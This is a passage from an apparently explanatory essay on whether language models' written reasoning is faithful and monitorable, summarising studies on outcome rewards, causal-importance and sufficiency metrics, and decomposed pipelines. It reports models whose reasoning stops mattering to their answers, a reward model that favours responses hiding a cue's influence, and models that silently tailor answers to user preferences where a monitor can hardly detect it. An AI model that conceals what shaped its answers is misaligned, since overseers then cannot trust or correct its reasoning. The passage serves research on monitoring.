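*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) used two measures to test whether models come to rely on their written reasoning when training rewards only right answers.

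The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), comes from interrupting the model. A program cuts a chain of T tokens after the first k and makes the model answer at once. Let p(k) be the probability that the model then gives the answer it gave after the full chain, and p(T) the same probability with nothing cut. The score is

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p(1), p(T)) + JS(p(2), p(T)) + … + JS(p(T), p(T))]

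where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives 14 days a probability of 0.95 wherever the program cuts chain A. Its CIR is 0, because the text made no difference. If the probability is 0.25 for the first 80% of the chain and 0.95 after that, CIR is about 0.34 (using base-2 logarithms).

CIR depends on the model's behaviour as well as the text, so it could differ between the two models that wrote chain A. It is less informative about when the text mattered. If a model works out the answer in the first tenth of a long chain and spends the rest checking it, its CIR is near 0, even though the first tenth determined the answer.

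The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether another reader could get the answer from the chain. A program deletes the answer from the text, and GPT-4o-mini follows the remaining steps to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test, since a chain can pass with steps missing. SR also doesn't check whether the steps are true. Chain B could pass because a reader who follows its steps gets 12 days with or without the question.

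### Training on answers alone

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that hadn't yet had this kind of reinforcement learning, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. CIR fell in 19 tasks and SR in 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

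The likely explanation is that the models didn't need the reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, without a chain. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was on average 5 points less accurate than the direct one. Where either measure had ended high, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate. A low CIR on an easy task may therefore be harmless in itself, but reading the chain would not show how the model solved the task.

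The decline doesn't always happen. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, training on answers alone raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This result is encouraging for process supervision, which researchers have mostly tested on mathematics, but it comes from one small model.

One of the two remedies that worked was fine-tuning the model on a few worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero.

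| Worked solutions | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | About 0.18 to 0.28 | About 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

The other remedy needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer, and rewarding one generally raised both. Final accuracy was about the same as with answer rewards alone, although in extra runs with the CIR reward it rose more slowly at first. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the chains after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. They repeated the CIR experiment with three more random seeds but lacked the resources to repeat the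 SR experiment.

These rewards make the reasoning more useful to the model and to a reader, but they don't check it against the context. A model that consistently misread leaflets and reasoned from its misreadings could score well on both rewards.

### Finding the steps that mattered

CIR gives one score to a whole chain. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues examined whether a reader can tell from the text which single steps mattered. They measured a step's importance by its advantage, which is how much writing that step changes the model's chance of reaching its final answer. They estimated each chance from 50 rollouts.

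Two steps from one geometry solution show how hard it is to tell from the text whether a step affected the answer. The first mentions a possible error in the problem setup, and the second mentions a possible error in the coordinates of point A. They read almost alike, but the first had no effect, while the second exposed a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

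Du and colleagues then trained language models as critics to find steps that changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps made up under 2% of all steps in the main test. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the critics' most confident picks were right, close to the most that measurement noise allowed. In solutions with correct answers, only 8% to 16% were right, although the noise allowed up to 72%. Part of the difference may be that wrong solutions often go wrong in the line that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

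This is a problem for anyone who wants a step scorer to identify which steps produced the answer. It matters less for a scorer that only judges whether steps are correct, since a reader can check correctness from the text and the context.

Advantage can also miss a step the model needs. For example, if almost every rollout from the start of chain A divides 28 by 2, the written division has an advantage near zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and say that advantage measures what a step adds to the model's expected result, not whether the argument could do without it. CIR instead makes the model answer without writing the missing steps.

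### A preference for leaving out the cue

A reward model that scores the text without access to the computation may favour one kind of account over another. Chua and Evans (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* They added cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" and selected cases in which the answering model switched to the suggested answer. They sampled that model repeatedly to get pairs of responses with the same answer, only one of which described the cue's influence.

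GPT-4o then acted as a reward model and rated each response separately from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, it preferred the response that omitted the cue's influence in 63% of pairs from a Gemini model and 71% of pairs from a Qwen model. A reward based on the final answer would have scored the two responses equally. Some prompts included an instruction not to be swayed by the cue, which would justify a lower score for a response that admitted being swayed. But the preference was also strong for cues without that instruction.

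The preference is understandable, because it looks like poor reasoning when a model concludes that one option fits best and then defers to the professor. A confident argument for the professor's option looks better, even though it hides why the model chose that option.

The result is only indirect evidence about training. Chua and Evans had no access to the developers' reward models, so they used GPT-4o as a stand-in, and they didn't train a model on its ratings. GPT-4o also rated whole responses rather than individual steps. The responses came from DeepSeek-R1 and early reasoning versions of Qwen and Gemini, which are old by now. Still, training pressure on visible reasoning can make it less informative to overseers.

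A related question is how often the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each prompt revealed a user preference, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in a tool result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. The researchers counted answers that took the user's side even though the reasoning never recorded a decision to tailor them.

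For all 15 models, such answers were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the preference came through a tool. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In some cases, the gap narrowed only because the reasoning became less open about preferences in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers from eight of the models. Given a tailored and an untailored case, it ranked them correctly 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer raised this by only 1 or 2 points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.

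Each question had two sides, so some answers would have agreed with the user anyway, and a silent match does not always indicate a hidden influence. Gema and colleagues say that they did not test whether the reasoning caused the answer. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used a model's internal activity, recorded before it wrote any reasoning, to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of a language model that read the whole chain.

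The results are better when a model has to work something out to use the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on eleven models and compared hints that state the answer with hints that yield it only after a calculation. It found that the reasoning remained useful to a monitor when the hint required a calculation.

### Passing on only the written result

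Another approach is to build the system so that the answer must depend on the text. Ought developed this idea in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023). A program divides a task among separate calls to a language model and gives each call only what it needs, including the written results of earlier calls. For example, to find out what placebo a clinical trial used, one call can select the relevant paragraph and another can answer from that paragraph alone.

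For Mrs Ito, the first call could read the leaflet and write, "She takes 2 tablets a day, and a box holds 28." The second call would receive only that note and a request for the number of days, so it couldn't take 14 from the user's remark about a friend's box. If someone changed the 28 in the note, a competent second call would change its answer to match.

This ensures that the second call uses the note, but not that the note reflects how the first call reasoned. The first call could still settle on 14 and then rationalize it by writing a note with 4 tablets a day and a box of 56, and the answer would still depend on that note. Comparing the note with the leaflet would expose the false numbers, so the two kinds of check work well together. The second call might also draw on its training data, which no program can withhold.

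Ought's designs also avoid training all the calls together on the final result. Reppert and colleagues argue that this lowers the risk from imperfect feedback, but it gives up a powerful way to improve performance. They expected that, unless developers had better infrastructure for process supervision, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" it on performance.

The method also requires a person to work out how to divide each task, test the program, find the call that failed and redesign it. A single run can take hundreds or thousands of calls. This work can improve accuracy, which rose from 25% to 65% for describing placebos and from 71% to 98% for deciding whether a trial had used one. But a simple keyword search reached 94% on the second task, so not all of that effort was necessary.

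The most serious drawback is that a later call can't recover what an earlier one leaves out. In one task, the program had to report how well trial participants kept to their treatment. The simplest version wrongly answered 51 times that the paper didn't mention this, each time because the first call had selected a paragraph without the information. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77% when the right passages were supplied. The best redesigned program reached 70%.

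The same thing would happen if the first call left the age rule out of its note about Mrs Ito. A model writing a single chain can go back to the leaflet and find the rule, as some rollouts from chain C might. The second call has only the note, so it would divide 28 by 4 and answer 7 days.
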